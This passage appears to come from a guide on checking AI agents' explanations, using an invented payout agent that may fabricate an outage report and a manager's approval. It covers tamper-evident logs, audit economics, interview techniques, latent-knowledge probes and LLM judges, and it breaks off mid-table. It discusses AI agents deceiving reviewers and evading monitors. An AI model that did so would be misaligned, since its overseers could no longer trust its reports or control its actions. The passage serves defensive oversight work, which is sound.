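An *append-only log* lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. If only permissions enforce this, anyone who gains control of the log store can remove the restriction. A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable even then.

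A *hash function* turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the text should give a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *m*ₖ),

where *m*ₖ is entry number *k*, *h*ₖ is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it.

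A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Each entry is the number of timeouts in one hour. Each new fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new entry, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The chain starts from 1. In this version of the payout case, there were only four timeouts at 2 a.m., and someone later changes the 4 to 212.

| Hour | True entry | Fingerprint | Entry after tampering | New fingerprint |
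|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 0 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 2 a.m. | 4 | 965 | 212 | 176 |
| 3 a.m. | 0 | 5 | 0 | 471 |
| 4 a.m. | 2 | 157 | 2 | 645 |

The check works like this:

1. At the end of the night, the log store sends the last fingerprint, 157, to a separate system that the payout agent can't reach.
2. On Friday afternoon, someone changes the 2 a.m. entry to 212 but leaves the fingerprints alone. A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 176 at 2 a.m., where the log has 965, and knows that something has changed.
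3. A more careful intruder also replaces the later fingerprints with 176, 471 and 645. Every entry in the log now agrees with every fingerprint.
4. The reviewer compares the last fingerprint, 645, with the 157 in the separate system, and the tampering is obvious.

The careful intruder's log is coherent, so a reviewer who looked only at the log couldn't find fault with it. The only protection is one number that the intruder couldn't change. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991. A company they founded went on to publish fingerprints in *The New York Times*, so an intruder would have had to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper to avoid detection.

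The toy function is too weak for real use. If the intruder also changed the 3 a.m. entry from 0 to 531, that entry's fingerprint would return to 5 and the last fingerprint to 157. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to make finding such a substitution practically impossible.

Even a strong chain shows only that the entries are the same ones the log store received. If another program wrote 212 false timeouts into the log at 2 a.m., the chain would preserve them. If the agent acted through a route the log doesn't cover, the action would be missing even though the chain was intact. Entries are also open to tampering until the log store sends the next fingerprint off-site, so sending one every morning leaves them exposed all night. And if the timeouts are real but a backup caused them, the chain protects an accurate log that the agent has misinterpreted.

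A chain is more useful against invented histories. If the fingerprint covering last month's outage report reached an outside system last month, the agent can't have made up the report on Friday. It could still have written a false report last month, but it would have had to plan ahead.

### Signed content credentials

A *digital signature* is better evidence of who wrote an entry than a fingerprint, which doesn't identify the writer. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

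The best-known system for attaching signed provenance to images, video and documents comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations set up in 2021. Its *content credentials* combine statements about a file, such as which camera took a picture or which program edited it, with a fingerprint of the file and a signature over both. Software that checks a credential does three things:

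1. It recalculates the file's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the credential.
2. It uses the public key to check the signature.
3. It checks whether a trusted organisation issued the certificate that connects the key to a named signer.

If all three checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and whoever signed it could use that key. This is strong evidence against an outside forger. If Bank of America had signed its confirmation letters digitally and Grant Thornton had checked the signatures, Parmalat could not have produced a valid letter with stationery and a copied signature. But Parmalat could have signed its own accounts, including the nonexistent €3.95 billion, and the signature would have been valid even though the accounts were false.

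The key may also belong to a device rather than a person. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene as easily as one of a real event. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service after a photographer got one of its cameras to attach a validly signed but false credential to an image it hadn't taken.

A missing credential is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine documents carry one. If 5% of genuine documents carry a credential and no forgeries do, a genuine document is 0.95 times as likely as a forged one to lack it, so its absence is almost no evidence. If 99% of genuine documents carry one, the ratio falls to 0.01 and a missing credential is strong evidence of forgery. The retailer could make a missing signature similarly informative by requiring one on all of its own approvals.

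Such a signature should cover the exact line of configuration and the time when permission ends. If Dana signed only the word "approved", the agent could attach the signature to any request, but it couldn't use a signature for a one-hour change to switch the hold off until Monday. The same design would catch an agent that falsely claimed a reviewing agent's approval, as long as it couldn't use the reviewing agent's key. A valid signature wouldn't show that Dana or the reviewing agent had examined the change before signing.

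### More audits, more concealment

A company with better records might audit them more often. In a model by Gans and Holden (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, October 2026), more audits can lead the remaining violators to conceal more.

In a made-up example of one way this can happen, a hundred people could each gain by breaking a rule, with gains spread evenly between nothing and £50,000. Anyone an audit catches pays £100,000. Audits always catch violators who hide nothing, but for £16,000 a violator can create false records that fool 80% of audits. Everyone knows these figures and chooses whatever pays best.

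| | 10% of people audited | 40% of people audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | £18,000 | £24,000 |
| Violators | 80, all open | 52, all concealed |
| Violators caught | 8 | About 4 |
| Chance that someone who passes an audit is a violator | 0% | 46% |

Quadrupling the audits prevents 28 violations but halves the number of violators caught, so a manager who judged the problem by the number of cases found would overestimate the improvement. Passing an audit also becomes much weaker evidence of compliance. A clean result proves that a person is following the rule when audits are few, but when there are many, it lowers the chance that they are breaking it only from 52% to 46%.

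The result depends especially on the assumption that audits become more frequent but no harder to fool. If tamper-evident records meant that concealment fooled only 10% of audits, a concealed violation would cost £52,000 on average at the higher audit rate. Nobody would conceal violations, only 20 people would break the rule, and audits would catch eight of them. The retailer should therefore make its logs hard to falsify before it spends more on auditing them.

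An AI agent may not weigh fines and costs as these people do, but training that penalised only the violations a monitor detected could have a similar effect by rewarding whatever behaviour the monitor missed.

More monitoring can also overwhelm the people who investigate its alerts. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect a firm's violations. In the model, a partial investment in AI monitoring can create congestion without deterring violations. When human reviewers are scarce, the monitor's false alarms matter as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

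Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a monitor flags four of the five along with 100 honest actions. If staff have time to examine only 26 of these flags a day, chosen at random, they will find one harmful action a day on average. A monitor that flagged all five, with as many false alarms, would raise the average only to about 1.2. If the original monitor flagged 20 honest actions instead of 100, staff could examine every flag and would find all four harmful actions.

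## Questions that make a false story hard to keep consistent

The careful intruder who rewrote the payout log made all its entries agree but couldn't reach the system that held one fingerprint. Real events leave many such records, mostly by accident. The best argument for checking whether a story fits together is that someone inventing a story has to make it match every record a reviewer might look at, while a true story already matches them.

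### Why events are hard to fake

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis (not the C. I. Lewis of the agreeing witnesses) imagines President Nixon pressing a button that launches nuclear missiles, and asks what it would take for the world to go on exactly as if he hadn't. One small miracle in a wire would stop the missiles, but it would leave traces of the press. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the wire is warm, a tape has recorded the click, the gin bottle is emptier, and light carrying the image of his finger has left through the window. Erasing each trace would take a different kind of miracle, because whatever cools a wire won't rearrange the magnetic grains on a tape.

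Lewis explains this by an "asymmetry of overdetermination". An event seldom has more than one or two sufficient causes, but it leaves many traces, and many separate combinations of those traces would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that it happened. He adds in an aside that even if one trace, taken alone, could have been faked, others may show that nobody had the means to fake it.

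Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, uses this asymmetry to defend sciences such as geology, which can't rerun the past in a laboratory. A geologist can tell that a volcano erupted from any of a huge number of small samples of ash. A perfect crime is difficult for the same reason, because the criminal has to remove each trace separately. Investigators can therefore look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than its rivals do. Cleland's examples for the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs are iridium and shocked quartz in rock from the right period. No known volcanic process could have produced so much shocked quartz.

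Cleland writes about erasing the traces of an event, and someone who invents an event has the reverse task of creating them. If last month's outage really stopped all payouts for three hours, the bank's records will show a three-hour gap and then a rush of payments. There will also be messages from suppliers asking where their money was, an alert on an engineer's phone, and complaints in the company chat. If a forger writes only an incident report, the absence of these other traces contradicts it, whereas an honest agent's report will match them even if the agent doesn't know they exist.

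Philosophers dispute the physics in Lewis's analysis, and *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that the analysis fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. But a reviewer needs much less than Lewis claimed. Cleland allows that a set of traces may make a past event only highly probable, which would be more than enough for a decision about a payment control.

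*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) raises a more serious problem for review, arguing against Cleland that traces can determine what happened and still leave investigators unable to find out. Lewis says that most traces are too small, too scattered or too complicated for any detective to interpret. He also says that the asymmetry needs a complicated world and would not hold in one that contained a single atom. Office software is closer to that simple world than Nixon's study is, and a forger can fake an outage by filling in six boxes if a six-box form is the retailer's only record of it.

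The argument for coherence checks works only if the reviewer can reach records that the forger did not choose. Suppose a real outage would have left records in 20 places, and a forger has faked 15 of them. A reviewer who checks three of the 20 places at random will find a record missing about 60% of the time, but will never find one missing by checking only the three records that the forger attached.

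### Prepared liars

Police interviewers often treat a contradiction as a sign of lying. In *The inconsistent suspect*, Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag reviewed experiments that tested whether it is. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall had already given a reason for doubt with their "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. It holds that liars prepare a story and repeat it because they know they mustn't contradict themselves, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, losing some details and adding others.

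In one of Granhag and Strömwall's experiments, people watched a staged violent incident and then gave three interviews over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied to protect the attackers. The researchers found no direct contradictions in any of the statements they analysed, and liars repeated and omitted details about as often as truth-tellers did. Liars can also coordinate their stories. In a small 1994 experiment, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six others invented a visit, and the lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did.

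Vredeveldt and colleagues calculated how well consistency indicated honesty in the studies that counted consistent details. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty ranged from 0.5, in the zoo experiment, to 2.0. Asking the payout agent to describe the outage again would probably be even less informative, because the agent can reread its first answer before giving the second.

### Questions nobody prepared for

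A prepared story covers only the questions that the liars expected. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues exploited this in an experiment published in 2009, which they describe in *Outsmarting the Liars*. Some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only pretended they had. Every pair had time to prepare, and an interviewer then questioned each person alone.

The interviewer first asked participants ordinary questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where the nearest diners sat and who finished eating first, and asked them to sketch the layout. Participants later confirmed that the spatial questions and the sketch had surprised them. Comparing partners' answers to the expected questions distinguished lying pairs from honest ones no better than chance. Liars' sketches and spatial answers matched less well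 than those of honest pairs, and this difference correctly classified up to 80% of pairs.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* lists later experiments, with adults and with children, that support the method. But Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) found in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* that unanticipated questions didn't raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. The 80% in the restaurant experiment came from comparing the two partners' answers, whereas Parkhouse and Ormerod asked interviewers to judge for themselves. A reviewer who tries the method should probably write down both sets of answers and count the matches.

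*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* tested a situation closer to the work of AI agents. Liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer and used a cover story, while honest participants planned to install presentation software. An interviewer stopped and questioned both groups before they could act. Again, neither human nor automated coding of the answers showed the predicted differences.

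Surprise questions also become less effective once liars expect them. In a doctoral thesis, *Inconsistencies as cues to deception*, 144 participants visited a restaurant and used it as an alibi. Liars who knew beforehand that they would have to draw it gave more details than truth-tellers. If a company asked every agent the same five questions, they would soon stop being a surprise, particularly if the transcripts ended up in training data.

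Interviewers can also make a prepared story harder to repeat. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* combined specific questions, pressure to answer quickly, a long gap between interviews, and no warning of the second interview. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers. Time pressure and a long gap probably matter little to a language model, which has a perfect transcript within a session. A reviewer could get some of the same effect by questioning the model in a new session, where it can't see its earlier answers.

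### Holding evidence back

Investigators who already have evidence can choose when to mention it. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in a 2005 mock-theft experiment described by Vredeveldt and colleagues. Guilty participants took a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop. Innocent ones moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups had reason to leave fingerprints on it. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at the start, a thief can say that he moved the briefcase. If the interviewer waits, the thief may already have said that he never touched it. Liars' and truth-tellers' accounts were equally consistent with the evidence when they heard about it early, but liars' accounts were less consistent when they heard about it late.

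The next year, Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 police trainees to plan their interviews around the evidence and hold it back, and let another 41 interview however they liked. Each trainee questioned one suspect. Vrij and colleagues report that the trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly and the untrained ones 56.1%. The training made liars contradict the evidence more often but had no significant effect on honest suspects, so the method seems to do innocent people little harm.

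A later set of meta-analyses, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports each difference in consistency as *g*, the number of standard deviations between the average truth-teller and the average liar. The last column converts *g* into the chance that a random truth-teller would be more consistent than a random liar, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

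| What the researchers compared | *g* | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's repeated statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The group result isn't statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a difference either, so the restaurant experiment may have been unusually successful. The result for outside evidence is much stronger, especially when interviewers revealed it late or a little at a time. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) also favours late and gradual disclosure, but warns that small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects.

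Claims for the wider family of methods need similar caution. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* reports 71% overall accuracy for techniques that make lying harder, including surprise questions, against 56% for standard ones. But accuracy was only 67% for both truths and lies, and an overall figure can't be higher than both of its parts unless it comes from a different set of results. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* reanalysed the data, separating people's judgments from statistical classification, and found a much smaller advantage.

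Holding evidence back should also work on an AI agent, since it depends on what the agent has seen, not on how hard it finds lying. In the version of the payout case where a backup caused the timeouts, the reviewer can look up the backup first and then ask what else was using the database at 2 a.m. If the agent answers that nothing unusual was running, and its session record shows that it had read the job schedule, the reviewer has caught it in a false statement. A reviewer who mentions the backup first gives the agent a chance to argue that the hold can't handle backups and should be removed. The method still needs a job schedule and a session record that the agent didn't write.

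### Two provers

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the separate interview. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson added a second prover. The two provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questioning starts. Their paper compares the provers to suspects with a carefully prepared joint alibi.

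Suppose two provers, Ada and Max, say that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no neighbouring countries match. The map has 100 borders. In each round, the verifier does three things:

1. Pick a border at random and ask Ada for the colours of the countries on either side.
2. Pick one of those two countries at random and ask Max for its colour.
3. Reject the claim if Ada's two colours are the same, or if Ada and Max disagree about the country.

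If Ada were alone, she could wait until the verifier asked for each colour, then choose one that fit her earlier answers. She might not get stuck until the verifier had asked about much of the map. Adding Max prevents this because he doesn't know which border Ada has to colour. His answer can depend only on the country he is asked about, so his possible answers in a round amount to one fixed colouring of the whole map.

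If the claim is false, Max's colouring must give the same colour to both sides of at least one border. The verifier has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that border each round. Ada must then either name the same colour twice and fail, or contradict Max about one of the two countries, and there is a 50% chance that the verifier chose that country. Each round therefore exposes a false claim with probability at least 1 in 200. The verifier sees only three colours per round, but after 1,000 rounds the chance that Max and Ada escape detection is below 0.7%.

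More generally, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that one prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an enormous amount of time. The same year, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers can do this for claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. On a map with more countries than there are atoms in the universe, random questions would almost never land on the one bad border. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this by having the provers encode the proof so that any error spreads through most of it and a few random questions will probably find it.

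Separation alone doesn't explain this success. If a map can't be correctly coloured with three colours, Ada and Max have no correct colouring to memorise, so even perfect preparation fails. An invented lunch, however, can be consistent, and the restaurant liars would have passed every interview if they had agreed on an answer to every possible question. Questioning them separately worked only because people can't prepare that many answers.

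### Two copies of one model

Suppose two people who made up a story about having lunch together are asked five questions they didn't plan for, each with four equally likely answers. They agree on any one answer by chance a quarter of the time, and on all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

Two copies of one language model tend to invent the same details because they learned from the same data, so their guesses aren't independent. If they choose the same answer to each question 80% of the time, they agree on all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. They don't need a secret arrangement to agree this often. A model that picks one of four answers 89% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over the other three, will match a copy of itself about 80% of the time.

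Honest pairs forget things, so suppose they agree on each detail 90% of the time.

| Who answers | Agree on one detail | Agree on all five | Likelihood ratio for honesty if all five match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pair | 90% | 59% | |
| Two human liars | 25% | 0.1% | 605 |
| Two copies of a lying model | 80% | 33% | 1.8 |

Full agreement is overwhelming evidence of honesty if the alternative is two human liars, but very weak evidence if the alternative is two copies of a lying model. Asking more questions strengthens the evidence slowly. With 20 details, full agreement favours an honest pair over two lying copies by about 10 to 1, but only 12% of honest pairs would agree on all 20. Questions with many possible answers, such as the exact minute when payouts resumed, are better because the copies have more ways to differ. A model from another company might also invent different details,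 though models from different companies share many errors.

If both copies have read the same forged incident report, they will agree on the exact minute too.

### Looking for truth inside one model

Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find out what a single model knows. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. For each statement, it records the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an output. It then trains a small formula, called a probe, to turn those numbers into a probability that the statement is true.

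Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Training only pushes down a penalty,

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²,

where *p*₊ is the probability for the yes statement and *p*₋ the probability for the no statement. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second stops the probe from calling everything 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

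Many properties besides truth have the consistency that this penalty rewards. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, shows this by adding an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", at random to each question. A probe could score yes as 1 and no as 0 for banana questions, and do the reverse for shed questions. Its probabilities for yes and no would always add up to 1 and it would never be unsure, so its penalty would be zero, although it would have learned only which word was added. The paper proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe can get zero penalty by tracking only that property.

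In practice, probes also picked up the random word instead of the right answer. When the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, probes often tracked her opinion. A fabricated approval from Dana is also an opinion in the text, so a consistency probe on an AI reviewer might detect Dana's supposed opinion and miss what the reviewer knew.

A simpler test compares the answers themselves. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and other colleagues asked models the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. Widely varying meanings were a useful sign that a model was making the answer up. The researchers didn't expect the test to catch errors that a model makes consistently, and it would often miss the copies that agree 80% of the time.

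Jiaxin Wen, who also led the experiment on models that learned to mislead human reviewers, proposed a richer test with colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). *Internal coherence maximization* looks for a set of true-or-false labels that support one another. For examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it tries to maximise

α × Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

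The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The contradictions are logical, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels to raise the score, occasionally accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck.

On tasks that included checking answers to school maths problems, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, and better than models trained on labels from paid workers. This is good evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge a model already has. But the method finds whatever concept best organises the examples for the model, which may not be the concept a person wants. When Wen and colleagues used the method to try to recover an arbitrary preference for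 poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Callum Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised elicitation methods on sets of questions where some other feature stood out more than truth, where true and false answers were unbalanced, or where some questions had no definite answer. No method they tried did reliably well on any of the three. Fabricated context could easily create the first kind of set, because its author wants the false story to stand out.

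### One complete false picture

All these tests are meant to expose an inconsistency in a false story. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a system whose false story might not contain one. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal calculations might represent the theft, but people watching the footage would see a diamond.

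ARC wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. People can train it only on cases where they know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out, while a *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the footage would believe.

Surprise questions don't expose a human simulator. It can apply a person's understanding of the world to the footage to build a complete picture in which the diamond is safe, then answer every question from that picture, including questions about the diamond's weight, the alarm or the thief's whereabouts. Two copies of a human simulator would always agree because they would calculate their answers from the same picture, whereas two people lying about a restaurant have to guess, and they agree on five unplanned details only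 once in 1,024 times.

One possible remedy is to prefer the simpler reporter. ARC objects that a human simulator needs to be only as complicated as a person's understanding, while a translator may have to become more complicated as the AI does. ARC was looking for methods that would work in the worst case, so its example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

A false picture of this kind also has to match whatever people can check for themselves. The payout agent might calculate, down to the minute, what every record would contain if the outage had happened, but that wouldn't put a three-hour gap in the bank's records. The worry is greatest when all the evidence people can reach has passed through the AI, or when they can't understand it without the AI's help.

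In 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. It paid $274,000 for promising ones, but none was a complete solution. ARC then turned to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reasons. Normally the AI predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond is there. A prediction that comes from some other internal process is a warning sign, even when all the AI's answers are consistent.

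In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. Probes on the models' middle layers could often find the correct answer even when the output was wrong. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between Alice and Bob prompts in how well scores ranked true statements above false ones, and 75% of the gap on questions harder than those it was trained on. An anomaly detector rated a random untruthful case as more suspicious than a random truthful one 95% of the time.

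The best probes were trained on questions with known answers, so they relied on outside information about what was true as well as coherence. The models had also learned a simple rule for when to answer incorrectly, and had not been trained to hide the correct answer from a probe.

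## Checking the action itself instead of the story around it

Like the best probes of the quirky models, a payout reviewer can start from something that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Here, that is the line of configuration, which will do the same thing whether or not last month's outage happened.

In *action-first review*, the reviewer starts with that line, works out what the action does and how much harm it could cause, and writes down a provisional verdict before reading the explanation. Only the parts of the explanation that the reviewer has verified can change the verdict.

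### The payout hold, in order

In the payout case, with some invented details, the review would go like this:

1. Read the line. It switches off the 48-hour hold until Monday for every supplier, not just the ones who complained.
2. Look up what that would affect. Using their own login, the reviewer finds that three suppliers have changed their bank details since Wednesday evening and are due £180,000 in tonight's payments.
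3. Write a provisional verdict. The reviewer refuses, because if any of those changes is fraudulent, the money will be gone before Monday.
4. List what would change the verdict. Here that would be evidence that the hold is stopping payments it should release, and permission for the whole weekend from someone entitled to give it.
5. Open the attachments and check those points. The timeouts are genuine, but they would also appear if the hold were working, so they change nothing. Dana, reached through the staff directory, says she approved one hour. That permits an hour at most, at a time when no payments are due.
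6. Look for a smaller action. The reviewer can phone the supplier who complained, using the number on file from before the bank details changed, and release that one payment.

If Dana had confirmed the whole weekend and the bank's records had shown legitimate payments getting stuck, the reviewer could have approved the full request. But the reviewer has to make the list in step 4 before reading the attachments. A reviewer who reads about an outage first may decide that the request needs proof of an outage, and then find that proof attached.

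An unverified attachment can still show the reviewer where to look. If it contains evidence that the hold works, that evidence can count against the request, since a dishonest requester would seldom invent it.

Some actions don't reveal their effects this easily. If a command downloads a program and runs it, the reviewer has to examine the program too. In other cases, whether an action is acceptable depends on permission. Sending a customer's file to a law firm is routine if the customer asked for it and a breach of privacy if not, so the reviewer has to verify the request before judging the action.

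### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewing only the action would also leave out information the reviewer needs, such as the company's payment policy and the list of changed bank details. Kumar and colleagues tested which material helps by giving an AI judge answers that other models had written from retrieved documents and asking it to list the errors. The judge saw the answer alone, with its real source, or with a source from a different question of the same type.

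| Shown with the answer | Known errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| A wrong but plausible source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The real source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

With the wrong source, the judge found more errors only because it complained about more of the text, and some of the extra complaints happened to be right. The middle column is less certain than the last one because a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a known error, and in a related test, a stricter matching method removed the advantage of seeing the source. Counting false complaints requires no matching, because every complaint about an error-free answer is false.

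A separate test on 1,100 claims avoided the matching problem. Kumar and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored 57–59% without the source document and 78–80% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more made almost no difference when the source was missing.

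They also tried adding a program that looked for contradictions within each answer. False complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3, but the share of errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. The answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent, so a check for coherence couldn't find the errors.

Even accurate material can mislead a judge if it shows only one of many acceptable answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a good human-written summary alongside the article it was using to check another summary, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. It seems to have treated every difference from the human summary as an error. On questions with only one right answer, a reference answer helped. A previously approved request could mislead a payout reviewer in the same way, since it shows one acceptable change but not what the new change does.

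A reviewer who doesn't know the rules can do harm. In another experiment, models' work initially met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After they revised it in response to complaints from a judge that hadn't seen those instructions, it met only 70%, compared with 87% when models were simply told to revise, without any complaints. An action-first reviewer therefore needs the policy from the start, taken from the company's own copy rather than from the request.

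### Evidence before the verdict

A judge can also settle on a verdict and then find reasons for it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge commit to its evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note.
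2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5.
3. The judge adds up the scores and ranks the summaries.

In most of the tests, one model wrote both summaries, which were paraphrases of each other with the same content. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, asked the judge for a verdict, then swapped the labels and asked again. The ranges below cover five judges.

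| How the judge decided | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Directly, with a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Using the four criteria, without fixed notes | 76–82% |
| Using fixed notes | 5–22% |

Judges with fixed notes also declared more ties. A tie is a reasonable verdict when the summaries have the same content, and it is less likely to change with the labels. But ties can't explain the whole difference. Judges that used the criteria without fixed notes declared ties in 71–84% of unlabelled pairs, yet still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed.

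When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition, verdicts moved towards it by 4 to 11 points under the direct method and by at most 2 points with fixed notes. Using the criteria alone increased the shift to 9 to 14 points, possibly because a checklist gives a judge more places to record a good impression.

The judges were small open models, they assessed only summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The labels were also irrelevant by design, so the experiment can't show whether fixed notes would make a judge ignore a label that mattered, such as a verified approval.

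Writing evidence down also doesn't force a judge to follow it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges could answer that the evidence about a claim was mixed, but they sometimes chose a side anyway. When they had to list the evidence for and against before deciding, they usually listed the evidence they then ruled against. Two open-weight judges did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A company could reduce this problem by having a program apply the final rule. For example, the program could refuse any change to a payment control when the judge's notes list no verified approval.

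Sometimes a program can test the thing under review directly. *ProofPatch* (2026) checks whether statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, faithfully express the ordinary-language originals. Among 143 graduate-level statements, an AI judge flagged 78 as unfaithful, 40 of them correctly. Machine-checked evidence, such as a proof that a statement is false, flagged only eight, seven of them correctly. It was far more precise, but it missed at least 33 unfaithful statements that the judge caught. Similarly, a trial run on a copy of the payout service would show exactly which payments would go out, but not whether a thief owned the new bank accounts.

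### Warnings about intent

Wan and colleagues, whose polished false evidence raised belief in false claims, also tested a defence in which an "analyst" model describes what each piece of evidence seems intended to make people believe. The judge reads this description before the evidence. The defence reduced average belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models.

GPT-5's average rating of the hardest claims fell from 3.91 out of 5 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, 3.37 with GPT-5 and 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. Only GPT-4.1's warnings brought the rating below the midpoint. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made the intent behind it easier for GPT-4.1 to recognise.

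The experiment included no true claims, so nobody knows how much true evidence the warnings would lead a judge to doubt. It could be a lot, because the analyst's instructions call for a warning whenever evidence implies that the claim is true, which honest evidence also does. If a warning appears equally often on true and false evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it can make a judge more suspicious without helping the judge tell true evidence from false.

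Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge reads 900 true stories and 100 false ones, and accepts 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. If warnings lower both rates by 25 percentage points, the judge rejects 25 more false stories and 225 more true ones. The share of accepted stories that are false falls only from 8.0% to 7.1%.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because judges' belief in lies and in true updates moved together. A specific fact about where the evidence came from can be more useful than a general warning. In the same paper, the experimenters supplied a note saying that several identical reports were reprints of one wire story, so the judges didn't have to discover the copying themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but two other judges ignored it. A company that marks some attachments as verified should therefore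 test whether its AI reviewer uses the marks.

### Verified quotations

Software can easily verify that a quoted passage exists, and two early experiments on AI debate relied on this. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Experts who had read the stories argued for particular answers, and software highlighted any words they had taken directly from the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI experts. Its software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

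Both experiments compared a debate between two experts with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Right answers with one adviser | Right answers with a debate |
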